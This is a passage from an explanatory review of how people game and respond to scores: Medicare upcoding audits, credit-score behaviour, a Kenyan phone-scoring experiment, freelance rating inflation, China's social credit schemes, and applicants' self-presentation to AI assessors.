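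The auditor can't see the true rates, and Chang and colleagues prove that no one can measure exactly how willing an insurer is to game without them. The auditor can still rank insurers by estimating what each would have reported for the same patients. The first insurer would have reported 17 percent for the second insurer's members, so it is the worse offender. In practice, the auditor fits a statistical model that predicts diagnoses from patients' characteristics and their insurer, then changes the insurer in the model and compares the predictions.

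Chang and colleagues first tested their method on artificial data, where they knew which agents gamed most. It found the worst offenders with fewer audits than ranking by payouts, picking at random or looking for unusual records. On real Medicare claims, the method's ranking correlated with how common for-profit health care providers were, which researchers already suspected of encouraging upcoding. This supports the method, but only indirectly, since they had no list of proven offenders to check the ranking against.

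The method also needs the data to include everything about patients that affects both their diagnoses and their choice of insurer. If one insurer attracts people who are sicker in ways the records don't show, it will look as if it is cheating. The method also needs many decisions from each insurer. A lender might use a similar method to compare brokers who each submit hundreds of loan applications, but it would have much more trouble telling whether a single borrower with a low card balance had paid off the debt for good.

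## How borrowers respond to their own credit scores

The theory of strategic classification assumes that borrowers want a higher score for what it gets them, such as a loan or a lower interest rate. Some also want one because they see it as a measure of themselves. In a poll reported in FICO's *The Informed Borrower Opportunity* (2026), 83 percent of Americans said that maintaining or improving their credit scores was a priority that year. Two thirds were wrong or unsure about whether income counts directly toward a score.

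Interviews and surveys show how borrowers think about their credit scores and how they say they respond to them. Only a few randomized trials have tested how borrowers' behavior actually changes.

### Seeing oneself in a score

DuFault and Schouten (2018), in *Self-Quantification and the Datapreneurial Consumer Identity*, studied a large online forum for credit users, using posts from 2007 to 2017. DuFault, quoted by her university (UAlbany, 2018), says that people who had had credit problems looked for ways to raise their scores and over time came to "feel that their numbers are themselves". The scores made their lives difficult, but these people seemed to accept them willingly. DuFault thinks this was because they felt able to improve their scores.

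This partly fits Fourcade and Healy's claim that people come to see their position as deserved, but forum members also believed they could improve a low score. Companies that sell access to scores encourage this belief. Langley (2014) argues in *Equipping entrepreneurs* that these companies' products encourage borrowers to think of themselves as entrepreneurs, rational and hopeful about improving their position.

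People who post on a credit forum probably care more about their scores than most people do, since those unconcerned by a low score have little reason to join. DuFault and Schouten also presented their findings as creative nonfiction to protect members' privacy, which makes it hard to check their account against the original posts.

Experiments on advertising offer some evidence that a judgment based on people's behavior can change how they see themselves. *An Audience of One* (Summers, Smith and Reczek, 2016) studied ads that companies target at people because of what they do online. Ohio State University's *Targeted online ads can actually change how you view yourself* (2016) describes one of the experiments, in which 188 students browsed the web for ten minutes and then all saw the same ad for a restaurant serving "Refreshingly Sophisticated American Classics". The researchers told some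 students that the ad was chosen because of their browsing, told others that it was chosen because of their age, gender and similar facts, and gave the rest no explanation.

Students who thought the ad reflected their browsing were more likely to say it implied they had sophisticated tastes in food. They were also more likely to say they would buy a discount coupon for the restaurant. In another experiment, people who received an ad for a green product on the same basis saw themselves as greener and were more likely to donate to an environmental cause.

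A credit score also reflects what a person has done, so it might have a similar effect. But these labels were flattering, and a low credit score is not. Ads for outdoor products also had no effect on people uninterested in outdoor activities, which suggests that people accept a label only if they find it plausible. A borrower who blames a low score on a hospital bill might also reject the label.

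Interviews in Britain suggest that borrowers respond to their credit scores in different ways. In July 2025, the Centre for Responsible Credit, which campaigns for changes to the credit industry, published findings from interviews with 30 people on low to middle incomes. The score affected some people's self-esteem, and they used it to judge how "good" their financial decisions were. People with old defaults questioned why these still counted against them, since most had defaulted after something they couldn't control, such as losing a job or falling ill.

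### What borrowers do when they see the number

A disappointing score could lead a borrower to pay more reliably or to give up. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) provides the best evidence on this, from a randomized trial with 406,994 customers of the American student lender Sallie Mae. In June 2015, Sallie Mae began showing customers their FICO scores on its website. All customers in the trial could log in to see their scores, but the company sent quarterly emails to a randomly chosen 90 percent of them, saying that an updated score was available. The emails didn't include the score, so customers had to log in to see it. The website showed it on a dial, along with two reasons for it, such as late payments or a short credit history.

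Fewer than half of the people who were sent the emails opened even one in the first year, and 21 percent looked at their score, about 8 percentage points more than among customers who got no emails. After a year, 17.5 percent of customers without emails had recently been at least 30 days late on a payment. The emails lowered this share by 0.7 percentage points, or about 2,300 fewer late payers among the 326,609 people who received emails throughout the trial. The average FICO score rose by two thirds of a point.

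The effect on people who looked at their score was probably much larger. For every 1,000 customers who got emails, about 80 looked at their score only because of them, and about 7 fewer paid late. If the emails worked only by getting people to look, all 7 were among those 80, and looking would have cut their risk of a late payment by about 9 percentage points. By the same reasoning, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that looking raised their FICO scores by about 8 points.

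These larger estimates would be too high if the emails also worked in another way, such as by reminding people to pay their bills. Some customers stopped getting emails after three quarters, and a year later they were doing about as well as those who still got them. This suggests that repeated reminders did not matter much, although the first few emails may still have acted as reminders.

Homonoff and colleagues think the scores corrected people's overconfidence. Among the 3,511 customers who completed a survey, those who had received emails were more likely to know roughly what their score was and less likely to overestimate it. They knew no more than other customers about how to improve their credit, but most people in both groups already knew that paying on time helps. The emails seem to have taught people their approximate scores, whereas people in the advertising experiments changed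 their behavior after receiving a compliment.

The emails had the largest effect on customers who started with scores between 600 and 638. Their rate of late payment fell by 3.2 percentage points, compared with an average of 0.4 points for everyone else. Customers with scores below 600 may have had problems that were harder to fix, since two thirds of their overdue accounts were already at least 90 days late. But there is no sign in the estimates that the bad news made them give up and pay less reliably.

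Paying on time is an improvement, but it may not have lasted. The effect on late payments was no longer statistically significant after two years, though most of the gain in scores remained. Homonoff and colleagues also had data only on what lenders report to credit bureaus. They acknowledge that people may have protected their scores at the expense of something the bureaus don't record, such as savings.

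### Cutting back to protect a score

Half of the participants in the British interviews had been in financial difficulty during the previous year, but none reported defaulting on a loan or credit card. The Centre for Responsible Credit thinks some kept up their loan and card payments by falling behind on household bills, because they saw access to credit as vital. More than two thirds of all participants checked their score at least once a month, and a fifth did so at least weekly. Emails and app notifications from the companies that provide the scores seemed to encourage this checking.

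The Centre for Responsible Credit's *Credit score marketing needs urgent reform* (2026) describes the Centre's follow-up survey of more than 3,400 adults on low to middle incomes. About 54 percent checked their score at least once a month, a smaller share than in the interviews. Among borrowers, 32 percent said they had cut back on day-to-day expenses to preserve their score. This rose to 52 percent among people who checked more than once a week, after the researchers accounted for age, housing and income.

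Checking their credit scores often may make people anxious enough to cut their spending. But being close to missing a payment may also lead people to check more often and spend less, and a survey taken at one point in time can't distinguish between these explanations. A trial like Sallie Mae's could, if it also tracked what people spent on food and heating.

The survey also doesn't show how serious the cutbacks were, since someone who had only stopped buying takeaway coffee could say they had cut back on day-to-day expenses. The debt charity StepChange, in *Credit score barrier to seeking help with debt* (2026), nevertheless described this third of borrowers as going without essentials like food and heating.

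Changes that raise a borrower's credit score can also harm the borrower. Suppose two people each find £40 a month for a card payment, one by giving up takeaways and the other by leaving the heating off in winter. Both become more reliable payers from the lender's point of view, and their scores may rise by the same amount, because a credit file doesn't show how they found the money. But the second person has been harmed by going without heat.

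Worry about a credit score can also harm borrowers without making them more reliable. Three quarters of borrowers in the survey said they wouldn't ask their lender for help, and the Centre attributes this to uncertainty about whether asking would damage their score. StepChange told Big Issue that getting free debt advice has no effect on a credit score, so people who avoid advice to protect their score gain nothing. Borrowers may have better reason to worry about asking a lender to accept lower payments.

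### Borrowing more to look safer

Many people in the British interviews thought the best way to raise a score was to take out more credit and use it regularly. They may have got this idea partly from the companies that show them their scores, which also earn commission by finding customers for lenders. More than half of the survey respondents had received suggestions or offers of credit from these companies. Of those, 49 percent felt encouraged to borrow more than they could afford, and 43 percent acted on a suggestion.

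Within six months, 18 percent of the people who acted on a credit offer were struggling with the repayments, and about one in ten had missed a payment or defaulted. Some of them would probably have run into trouble anyway. The survey had no comparison group of similar people who received no offers, so it can't show how much of the trouble the offers caused.

The Centre for Responsible Credit's *Credit advertising and the FCA* (2026) gives an example of how ordinary advice about scores can encourage borrowing. Score providers often tell customers to keep their credit utilization below about 30 percent. Someone who owes £900 on a card with a £2,000 limit is using 45 percent of it. They can get down to 29 percent by paying off £320, or by opening a second card with a £1,100 limit and leaving it unused, because £900 is 29 percent of £3,100. The provider may earn a commission if they open the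 new card.

Paying off £320 leaves the borrower with less debt and is probably an improvement. Opening the second card is gaming the score if nothing else changes, since the borrower owes the same amount and is no better able to repay it. It becomes harmful if the extra credit leads them into debt they can't afford. But a spare card could also help them avoid a missed payment when their wages arrive late. Nobody knows when the card is opened whether it will make the borrower safer, because that depends on how they use it.

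### Adding good records to a credit file

People with short or damaged credit histories sometimes try to add better records to their credit files. One method is "piggybacking", in which someone with a long record of paying a credit card on time adds another person to the account as an authorized user. The account can then appear in the added person's file, even if they never use the card or pay the bill.

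Piggybacking, or being added to someone else's credit card account, is usually a way of gaming the score, because the new user gets credit for another person's payments. The clearest case is a stranger who pays to be added. The case is less clear when a married couple have paid a card bill together for ten years but only one of them is named on the account, because adding the other spouse gives that person a record they helped to earn. Piggybacking can also lower the new user's score if the main cardholder starts paying late.

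With a credit-builder loan, the lender typically puts the money, say $600, into a locked account while the borrower pays $50 a month for a year, plus interest or fees. The lender reports the payments to credit bureaus and releases the money once the loan is repaid. Borrowers are better off if they learn to set aside $50 a month or end up with savings for an emergency, but not if they make the payments by falling behind on the electricity bill, which may leave them worse off.

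In a lending circle, members pay a fixed amount into a shared pot each month and take turns receiving it. Kear (2017), in *Playing the credit score game*, studied circles that turn these informal payments into data that can affect members' credit scores. Kear describes this as people learning to "make themselves up" for the algorithms that assess them. The study is an ethnography of one case, so it can't show how much the circles raise scores compared with what would have happened without them.

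The division between gaming and improvement also fits lending circles poorly, because joining one can make a borrower's score more accurate without making her more reliable. Suppose a woman has paid into an informal circle for years without missing a month, but has no credit record. She joins a circle that reports to the bureaus, and her score rises. Her old score was too low because it left out her payments. Yet under the usual definition she has gamed the score, since she is exactly as reliable as before. Buying a place on a stranger's credit card, by contrast, makes a score less accurate for the lender.

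### Gaming a phone-based score in Kenya

Credit files record loans and payments, which are hard to fake. Some lenders in developing countries instead score people by how they use their phones. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) reports a field experiment in Kenya on how people game such scores. At the time, 27 percent of Kenyan adults had an outstanding digital loan. The researchers recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, who installed an app that recorded activity such as calls, texts and app use.

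Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making real loans, so they paid people if an app classified them as a certain type of person. One message offered up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings, about $10, if the app classified the user as a high earner. Making more phone calls doesn't raise anyone's income, so any change in behavior that raised the payment was gaming.

The researchers first recorded how people used their phones when they had no reason to change. High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, though phone use predicted income only weakly. They then offered small rewards for changing one behavior at a time, such as the number of texts sent. This allowed them to estimate how costly each behavior was to change. Their model assumes that each further change is harder than the last, so that someone who changes a behavior by Δ gains

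$$\beta\Delta - \tfrac{1}{2}c\,\Delta^2$$

where β is the reward for each unit of change and *c* is the cost. The gain is largest when Δ equals β divided by *c*. A standard rule for guessing income paid 0.395 cents for each text a person did not send, and the estimated cost was 0.035, so an average person would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The same rule paid 0.625 cents for each call made. Because calls had a cost of 0.48, it would lead the person to make only about one more.

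Björkegren and colleagues used these estimates to design a second rule that accounts for gaming. It kept most of the reward for calls but reduced the reward for not sending a text to 0.107 cents, which should change behavior by only about 3 texts a week. It also added a small penalty for evening texts, which are harder to change. This applies Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on data that people can easily manipulate.

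Finally, the researchers tested both kinds of rule on income, intelligence and other traits. Some participants knew only which trait the app was trying to guess, while others also saw the formula and could use sliders to calculate their earnings. The table shows the typical error across all the traits, which is the gap between what a person was paid and what they should have received.

| | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
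|---|---|---|
| Standard rule | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Rule that allows for gaming | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Showing people the standard formula increased its error by 23 percent. When people could see the rule designed to account for gaming, its error was only 9 percent higher than that of the hidden standard formula. A lender that has to explain its scores could therefore use such a rule to avoid much of the loss in accuracy, at least in a setting like this one.

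When the formula was hidden, participants often guessed wrong about what would help. About 61 percent of the estimated changes in behavior went in the direction the formula penalized, although most of these estimates were too imprecise to be informative individually. When participants could see the formula, they moved in the rewarded direction about three quarters of the time. This supports Fair Isaac's old warning that people who know a formula will game it. But participants had little chance to learn a hidden formula by trial and error, while real borrowers can apply repeatedly and share what they learn. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a scammer who spent months working out a lender's rules with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day.

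Other responses to phone-based lending are harder to classify. In a survey in Kenya and Tanzania, people named qualifying for a larger loan as one of their top five reasons for saving money in mobile accounts. People who keep the savings may be better able to repay, but those who deposit money just before applying and withdraw it afterwards are gaming the score.

The experiment also supports the theory's assumption that some people are better at gaming than others. Björkegren and colleagues estimate that someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change their behavior as someone at the 10th. People who described themselves as good with technology had an advantage of only about 9 percent, so a lender couldn't identify the people best at gaming just by asking about technical skill.

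Asking people how they would respond to a score may not work well either. In an appendix from August 2026, Björkegren and colleagues compare how hard it was for people to change their behavior in the experiment with estimates from hypothetical questions. The answers implied that the number of calls people made was about 1.4 times as hard to change as the number of texts they sent. In the experiment, it was about 14 times as hard.

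## Reputation scores on work platforms and in China

Lenders use credit scores mainly to predict who will repay, and any effect on borrowers' behavior is secondary. Some scores, however, exist largely to influence behavior. Work platforms use customers' ratings to control workers they do not employ, and some Chinese cities give residents points for volunteering and deduct them for breaking rules.

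### How a freelancer's rating is made

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) describes the rating system of a large online market for remote work such as programming, design and data entry. When a project ends, the employer rates the freelancer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. Skills and quality of work each count for 20 percent of the score, and availability, keeping to the schedule, communication and cooperation each count for 15 percent. A freelancer who gets a 3 for communication and a 5 for everything else therefore scores 4.7.

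The freelancer's overall rating is an average across projects, weighted by what each project paid, so a $900 job counts nine times as much as a $100 one. Profiles show a lifetime average and, more prominently, an average for the last six months. Freelancers rate employers too, but neither side sees the other's rating until both have submitted one or 14 days have passed. This prevents people from giving a bad rating in retaliation for one. About 82 percent of employers leave a rating.

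These averages affect people's income. Uber, the odd-job service TaskRabbit and the freelance site Upwork feed ratings into the algorithms that determine how visible workers are to customers, whether they qualify for bonuses, and whether they can keep working, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Gig Workers Push Back Against Their "Digital Boss"* (2022). An unreasonable complaint that a manager in an ordinary job could ignore usually counts toward a platform worker's average.

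### Why ratings rise

In early 2007, the average rating in the online freelance market that Filippas and colleagues studied was 3.74. By May 2016 it was 4.85, and the share of contracts with a perfect rating had risen from 33 to 85 percent. With so many perfect ratings, employers could no longer learn much from them when choosing among freelancers. Ratings also rose in four other online marketplaces, including one for renting homes and a competing market for freelance work.

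To test whether the freelancers were getting better, Filippas and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction that were less likely to drift. For several months the platform had also asked employers, in confidence, whether they would hire the same person again. About 15 percent answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4 percent gave a public rating of three stars or less. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28 percent publicly gave at least four stars. Over nine months, the confidential ratings fell while the public ratings of the same contracts rose slightly.

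Written comments also suggest that employers lowered their standards. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 stars in 2015. Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict star ratings from early comments, then applied it to later ones. The comments had become more positive, but not nearly enough to explain the rise in stars. The researchers estimate that more than half of the rise over six years came from lower standards. If the comments had become inflated too, the true share would be higher.

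Their explanation is that employers avoid giving bad ratings because the worker may complain or because they don't want to damage someone's livelihood. That alone would make ratings generous, but they keep rising because the harm done by a given rating depends on what everyone else gets. A freelancer with a 4 looks good when the average is 3.7 but bad when most people have a 5. An employer who found the work merely adequate then gives a 5 to avoid hurting the freelancer, which raises the average again and gives the next employer even more reason to be generous.

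A change on the platform helped to distinguish kindness from fear of retaliation as reasons for high ratings. After collecting the confidential ratings for ten months, the platform began showing future employers each freelancer's average. It released the ratings in batches, so a freelancer generally couldn't tell who had given a low one. Employers who feared only retaliation therefore had no reason to rate differently. But the ratings began to rise immediately, while the tone of written comments changed little. Employers seem to have become more generous because a low rating could now keep a freelancer from getting work.

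In the theory of strategic classification, scores become less informative because the people being scored game them. Here the score could lose information even without the freelancers doing anything, because the people rating them knew how harshly others would judge a low number. Filippas and colleagues conclude that making ratings matter is in tension with keeping them informative, and they leave open whether any design can avoid this.

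### A rating nobody could explain

Nearly everyone on one freelance platform had close to five stars, so the platform made its rating secret. To study how freelancers reacted, Rahman (2021), in *The Invisible Cage*, joined the platform, interviewed freelancers and the people who hired them, and read the company's messages and discussion boards.

Under the old system, freelancers knew that their rating was an average of their project ratings, with bigger projects counting for more. The new algorithm gave far fewer people a top score, and the company didn't explain how it worked. After finishing a project, some freelancers saw their score rise, while others saw it drop when nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Rahman's summary of the study, *Opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), quotes a highly rated freelancer who compared the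 system to a class graded on unknown criteria and asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" Freelancers couldn't appeal their scores, and those who thought they had worked out the formula couldn't confirm it, because the algorithm changed or treated others differently.

How freelancers responded depended on how much they needed the platform and whether their score had recently fallen. Gaskell's *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* reports that, among highly rated people who earned much of their income there, those whose score had dropped tended to experiment with ways to raise it, while the others did less on the platform to protect their score. Some freelancers who depended on the site also tried to persuade clients to pay them elsewhere, although the platform could suspend them for it. People with other sources of income looked for work elsewhere, but no other platform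 gave them access to the same clients.

None of these responses clearly improved the work. The hidden rating did spread out freelancers' scores again, which the stars had failed to do, but it's unclear whether the freelancers with higher scores were better. The company also lost its commission whenever a client paid a freelancer directly. The lack of clear improvement fits the theoretical argument that people can't deliberately improve on something they don't know about. The responses also suggest a problem that the theory leaves out, since good workers may take fewer jobs to avoid a score they can't predict.

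### Choosing customers to protect a rating

When workers do understand how a rating works, they have more ways to influence it. Rahman and Cameron studied this for several years as both workers and customers on a freelance site and a ride-hailing service. They found that workers had the most power before a job began, because the customer couldn't rate them yet. One driver told them, "I never start the trip for a passenger with a bad attitude". Some freelancers asked clients to promise five stars before they would accept the work.

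During a job, workers became more careful. Some offered a discount in return for a high rating, or asked a client they trusted to split one project into several contracts to get several good ratings. Others abandoned a job that was going badly and gave up their pay to avoid being rated. After a bad rating, workers could do little except file a dispute, which rarely worked. Constantly watching for signs of a bad rating also tired them out.

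Splitting a project is gaming, because the work is the same. If the formula weights ratings by pay, four $250 contracts rated 5 raise the average no more than one $1,000 contract rated 5, so splitting helps only if clients or algorithms also take the number of ratings into account. Turning away difficult customers is harder to classify. It may spare both sides a bad experience, but the rating then partly measures how well a driver guesses which passengers will rate generously. A passenger who seems rude because of a bad day or the driver's prejudice may also wait longer for a ride.

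The evidence on these platforms is fairly old. The ratings that Filippas and colleagues analyzed end in 2016, and Rahman and Cameron finished their fieldwork in 2019. Companies may have changed their formulas since, but customers still have reason to rate generously, and workers to be careful, wherever people can lose work because of a low score.

### China has no single citizen score

In China, "social credit" is a label for several separate systems. The government does not give every citizen one score that falls with each act of bad behavior and determines how they may live, though many people outside China believe it does. Brussee, in *China's social credit score*, calls this idea "more bogeyman than reality". The consultancy MS Advisory notes that individuals still have no unified score in 2026, and that officials are concentrating on companies.

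| System | Who is in it | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Court and regulators' blacklists | People and companies that broke particular rules | A public listing, with restrictions |
| Central bank credit records | Borrowers | A credit history |
| Corporate evaluation | Companies | A regional compliance rating |
| City schemes | Residents of some cities | Points and a grade |
| Sesame Credit | Customers of a private company | A three-digit score |

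The courts run the best-known blacklist. In 2013 the Supreme People's Court began publishing the names and partly obscured identity numbers of people who refuse to comply with court rulings, according to Cao (2026) in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*. People on the list face restrictions on travel, employment and financial services, Beijing Review reports. The restrictions are serious, but the list is not a score. People go on it for ignoring a court ruling, such as an order to repay a debt, not for being unkind to their neighbors.

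Regulators also have their own lists and are still adding to them. New rules from the market regulator took effect in July 2026. The financial regulator announced a list on which severe violators will stay for three years. Its rules were expected to take effect in October, according to Caixin's *China to Blacklist Severe Financial Violators for Three Years* (2026).

Chinese companies do get something close to the score that foreigners imagine for citizens. *Comprehensive Score* (Zumholz, 2025) describes a rating that combines a company's penalties, blacklist entries, and tax and environmental ratings. A national standard for it took effect in June 2025, but each region produces its own ratings. Xinhua's *China to set up framework for corporate credit evaluation* (April 2026) reported plans for unified rules, partly to help small companies get loans.

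Sesame Credit, a private product, added to the confusion. It came from Ant Financial, a company linked to the online retailer Alibaba, and scored customers partly on what they bought. According to The China Story's *Is China's Social Credit System As We Know It Dead?*, an Ant executive suggested that someone who bought beer might seem less trustworthy than someone who bought nappies. This is a clear example of dispositional inference. Friends' scores made up 5 percent of a customer's own score. The central bank rejected Sesame Credit in 2017, objecting to a system in which the same group assessed credit, lent money, processed payments and ran the marketplace. The score remained in use for commercial perks such as waived rental deposits.

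Translation has probably added to the confusion about China's social credit system. Brookings' *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real* notes that English speakers often translate the Chinese term for credit reporting as "credit scoring".

China's national policy allows individuals to be scored, within limits. In March 2025 the Communist Party and the government issued joint guidelines on social credit (reproduced with commentary in Backer 2025, *中共中央办公厅国务院办公厅关于健全社会信用体系的意见*). Local governments may evaluate individuals and use the results as a reference when offering rewards, but the evaluations must not include private information or anything unrelated to credit. Any measure that takes away a person's rights needs a basis in law or regulation. The government published a draft national law on social credit in November 2022, but it had not been enacted as of January 2026 (NPC Observer,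 *Social Credit System Development Law*).

### The city that gives everyone 1,000 points

City schemes come closest to the popular picture. Chuncheng Liu and Akos Rona-Tas studied one in detail in a northeastern Chinese city they call Meritown. Only 19 of about 330 Chinese cities had such a scheme, according to *Assessing China's "National Model" Social Credit System*, a summary of their study by SCCEI, a Stanford research center. Officials regard Meritown's scheme as a model, and it covers the widest range of behavior of any in China, so it isn't typical even of the 19.

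Every adult in Meritown, which has about a million people, starts with 1,000 points and an A grade. The 2019 rulebook contains 124 rules that add points and 265 that deduct them. Police and banks supply some of the data, and neighborhood and village staff report everyday behavior, such as how people dispose of their trash. A resident's total determines their grade, which is one of eight levels from AAA to D. Residents rated AAA get discounts on heating, and those rated D face police monitoring. Some offenses lower the grade immediately, such as a drunk-driving conviction, which takes someone from AAA to B.

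Most of what the city punishes was already against the law or other regulations, including 83 percent of these severe offenses. The penalties for legal conduct are more troubling. A quarter of the severe offenses are political, and two thirds of those involve petitioning the local government, which is legal but unwelcome to officials. The head of a company that goes bankrupt can also lose 50 points, whether the cause was reckless management or the loss of payments from its largest customer.

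The rules also affect people unequally. Twenty-eight percent of penalties apply to rural residents and 12 percent to urban residents, who have access to far more of the rewards. Government workers get more chances to earn points but come under closer scrutiny, and can lose points for playing cards at work. They must earn bonus points every year to remain eligible for promotion, and since 2020 only volunteering has counted.

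Liu and Rona-Tas did their fieldwork between 2019 and 2022, before the 2025 ban on including information unrelated to credit. A rule about trash would probably violate that ban, unless officials define credit very broadly.

### Public approval and actual conduct

Chinese people have generally approved of social credit in surveys. The political scientist Genia Kostka surveyed 2,209 internet users in 2018 and reported the results in *China's social credit systems and public opinion* (2019). Eighty percent approved and about 1 percent disapproved. Approval was higher among wealthier, better educated and urban people, who may have expected to do well. Most respondents used a commercial scheme such as Sesame Credit, and only about 7 percent said they belonged to one run by a local government, so the survey provides little evidence about what it's like to live under a city's rules.

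Survey respondents may also have hesitated to criticize the government, or may have known only what state media told them. *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China* (Xu, Kostka and Cao, 2022) tested the second explanation with about 750 college students. Students who read that the system could be used for repression supported it less. Reading that it helped maintain social order did not increase support, perhaps because the students had already heard this argument many times.

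It is much less clear whether social credit has changed how people behave. According to China Daily's *Market entities' credit performance up* (2026), China's tax authority reported that year that the number of creditworthy businesses was rising and that more companies were repairing their records. But good ratings also became more common on the freelance platform while employers' private opinions got worse, so a rise in good ratings doesn't show that conduct has improved unless other evidence confirms it.

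The courts' figures have a similar weakness. The number of people on the court blacklist fell in 2024 for the first time in a decade, and the courts have since added fewer people. Debtors may be paying more often because they fear the list. Courts may also have become more reluctant to list people because the 2025 guidelines told them to follow the listing procedures strictly. Comparing similar debtors in courts that were quicker and slower to list people would help show how much each explanation matters.

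### Good behavior where it counts

Even a score that improves the behavior it covers may make other behavior worse. The economist Jean Tirole (2021) explains why in *Digital Dystopia*, a theoretical paper about what happens when a government or company publishes ratings of people's conduct. In the model, people do good partly because they care about others and partly because they want others to think well of them. In simplified form, someone does a good deed if

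$$v + \mu\Delta > c$$

where *v* is how much they want to do it for its own sake, *c* is what it costs them, and μ is how much they care about their reputation. The remaining term, Δ, is how much the deed improves other people's opinion of them.

A public rating increases Δ for every act it covers, because more people learn of the act. It also affects good deeds that it doesn't cover. Suppose a man thinks there is a 50 percent chance that his neighbor is considerate. When he asks for help, considerate people help 80 percent of the time and inconsiderate people 20 percent. If she helps, his estimate rises to 80 percent, and if she refuses, it falls to 20, so helping rather than refusing is worth 60 percentage points of reputation to her.

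Now suppose the city publishes a high score for her, and he starts out 90 percent sure that she is considerate. If she helps, his estimate rises to about 97 percent, and if she refuses, it falls only to about 69 percent. Helping now makes a difference of 28 points, less than half as much as before. The difference is the same if she has a low score and he starts at 10 percent. She has less to gain by being kind to him because he has already formed an opinion of her from the score. If *v* is 2, *c* is 6 and μ is 10, she would have helped without the score (2 + 6 is more than 6) but won't with it (2 + 2.8 is less than 6).

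These numbers are only an illustration, and they hold only if the man doesn't adjust his expectations. But they show how a rating can move good behavior from private life, where only neighbors and friends see it, to public life, where it earns points. The effect disappears for people who would help regardless of their reputation, and it depends on people treating the score as a judgment of character.

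Tirole also considers a government that combines political obedience and ordinary decency in one rating. Many people might not think less of someone for petitioning the local government. But if Meritown residents see only that a neighbor's grade has dropped, they can't tell whether he petitioned or drove drunk. A resident may therefore give up petitioning to avoid looking like a drunk driver. A rating that includes friends' scores, as Sesame Credit's did, similarly gives people a reason to drop friends who are out of favor. Tirole finds that both methods of control work best where social ties are weak, because people who know each other well have less need of a score.

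Even if nobody intends it, drivers rated on passengers' comfort might keep their cars cleaner but pay less attention to cyclists, who don't leave ratings. The model shows that such shifts are possible but not how large they are in practice, and Tirole did not test it on data from Chinese cities.

### Standards, exit and repair

A platform chooses which qualities to rate and how much each one counts, but customers decide what three stars means. The standard therefore changes as customers become more generous, even though no one decided to change it. In Meritown, an office that answers to the mayor and the local Party secretary writes the rules down. Unlike Rahman's freelancers, residents can look up what loses them points. But officials can change the rules quickly. During the Covid pandemic, they deducted 10 points from people who didn't wear masks and awarded up to 100 to those who helped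 with disease control.

A freelancer can legally leave a platform, while a Meritown resident's score is tied to a national identity number. In practice, the difference is smaller for freelancers who earn their living on one site, because they would lose their clients and reputation there if they left. Leaving is much easier for those with another income. People on a court blacklist usually get off it by complying with the ruling.

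Freelancers on a platform repair a low rating mostly by completing more jobs. Suppose a freelancer's only job so far paid $1,000 and got a 3. To reach an average of 4.8, they need another $9,000 of work with perfect ratings, and the low rating makes that work harder to find. The bad job eventually drops out of the six-month average but stays in the lifetime average.

China has a formal procedure for repairing public credit records, under rules that took effect on April 1, 2026. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* (2025), a law firm's guide for companies, explains that minor violations stay public for up to three months, ordinary ones for three months to a year, and serious ones for one to three years. A company can apply for early removal after the minimum period if it has corrected the misconduct and met its obligations. The operator of the government's website must normally answer within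 ten working days. At the end of the maximum period, the record comes down automatically. A company that lies in its application gets a new record that stays up for three years. Companies can also challenge a record or a refusal, according to the State Council's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025).

These rights are more definite, at least on paper, than those Rahman's freelancers had. The central bank has gone further for small borrowers. Caixin's *The Economic Logic Behind China's Credit Amnesty* (2025) reports that, under a one-time policy, the bank agreed to remove records of overdue personal debts of up to 10,000 yuan from 2020 to 2025 if people repaid them in full by March 31, 2026. The policy keeps these repaid debts from counting against borrowers, but lenders lose some information because a borrower who once paid late now looks the same as one who never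 did.

Meritown's residents can appeal online or earn back lost points through good deeds. These deeds don't have to be related to the offense or help the person harmed. For example, a resident who loses 50 points for abusing a family member can regain them by volunteering for 300 hours.

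## How applicants and workers behave when AI assesses them

The freelancers in Rahman's study didn't know what their platform's algorithm rewarded, so some experimented and others took on less work. When an employer tells job applicants that AI will assess them, they often have to guess what it rewards too. Some describe themselves differently to suit it, and others decide the interview isn't worth doing.

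### Trying to seem analytical

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. People who expected an AI to assess them tended to stress their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion, compared with people who expected a human assessor.

In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college that would assess how they approached a task. Those who imagined being assessed by an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59 on a seven-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82) than those who imagined a human assessor. Both gaps are a little over 0.4 standard deviations. At that size, a random person from the AI group would describe themselves as more analytical than a random person from the other group about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect.

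The effect was smaller in some of the other studies. It was 0.30 standard deviations in a representative sample of American adults and 0.25 among 278 freelancers who applied for a real event-planning job, though the researchers couldn't fully randomize which version of the job each freelancer saw. In another study, 1,789 people hoping to join a pool of research participants ranked four analytical and four intuitive attributes by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical attributes add up to 10 if they take the top four places and 26 if they take the bottom four. The median total was 18, an even mix, for people who expected a human to judge the ranking, and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

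Goergen and colleagues also estimated how this might change who gets hired. In one study, people described themselves twice, at least four days apart, and some faced an AI on one occasion and a human on the other. In a simulation with an example cut-off, where an employer accepted only people who rated themselves above 6 out of 7 on analysis, 27 percent would be selected only under AI assessment. The figure probably overstates the effect of AI, because people rarely give exactly the same answers twice, and some would cross the cut-off even if the assessor stayed the same.

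In the same study, people who described themselves with no assessor averaged 5.42 for analysis, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. So people adjust their self-presentation for human assessors too, but by less. This needn't be dishonest, since someone who is both analytical and intuitive can truthfully stress either. It is gaming only if it raises the person's score, and that depends on the traits the AI scores highly.

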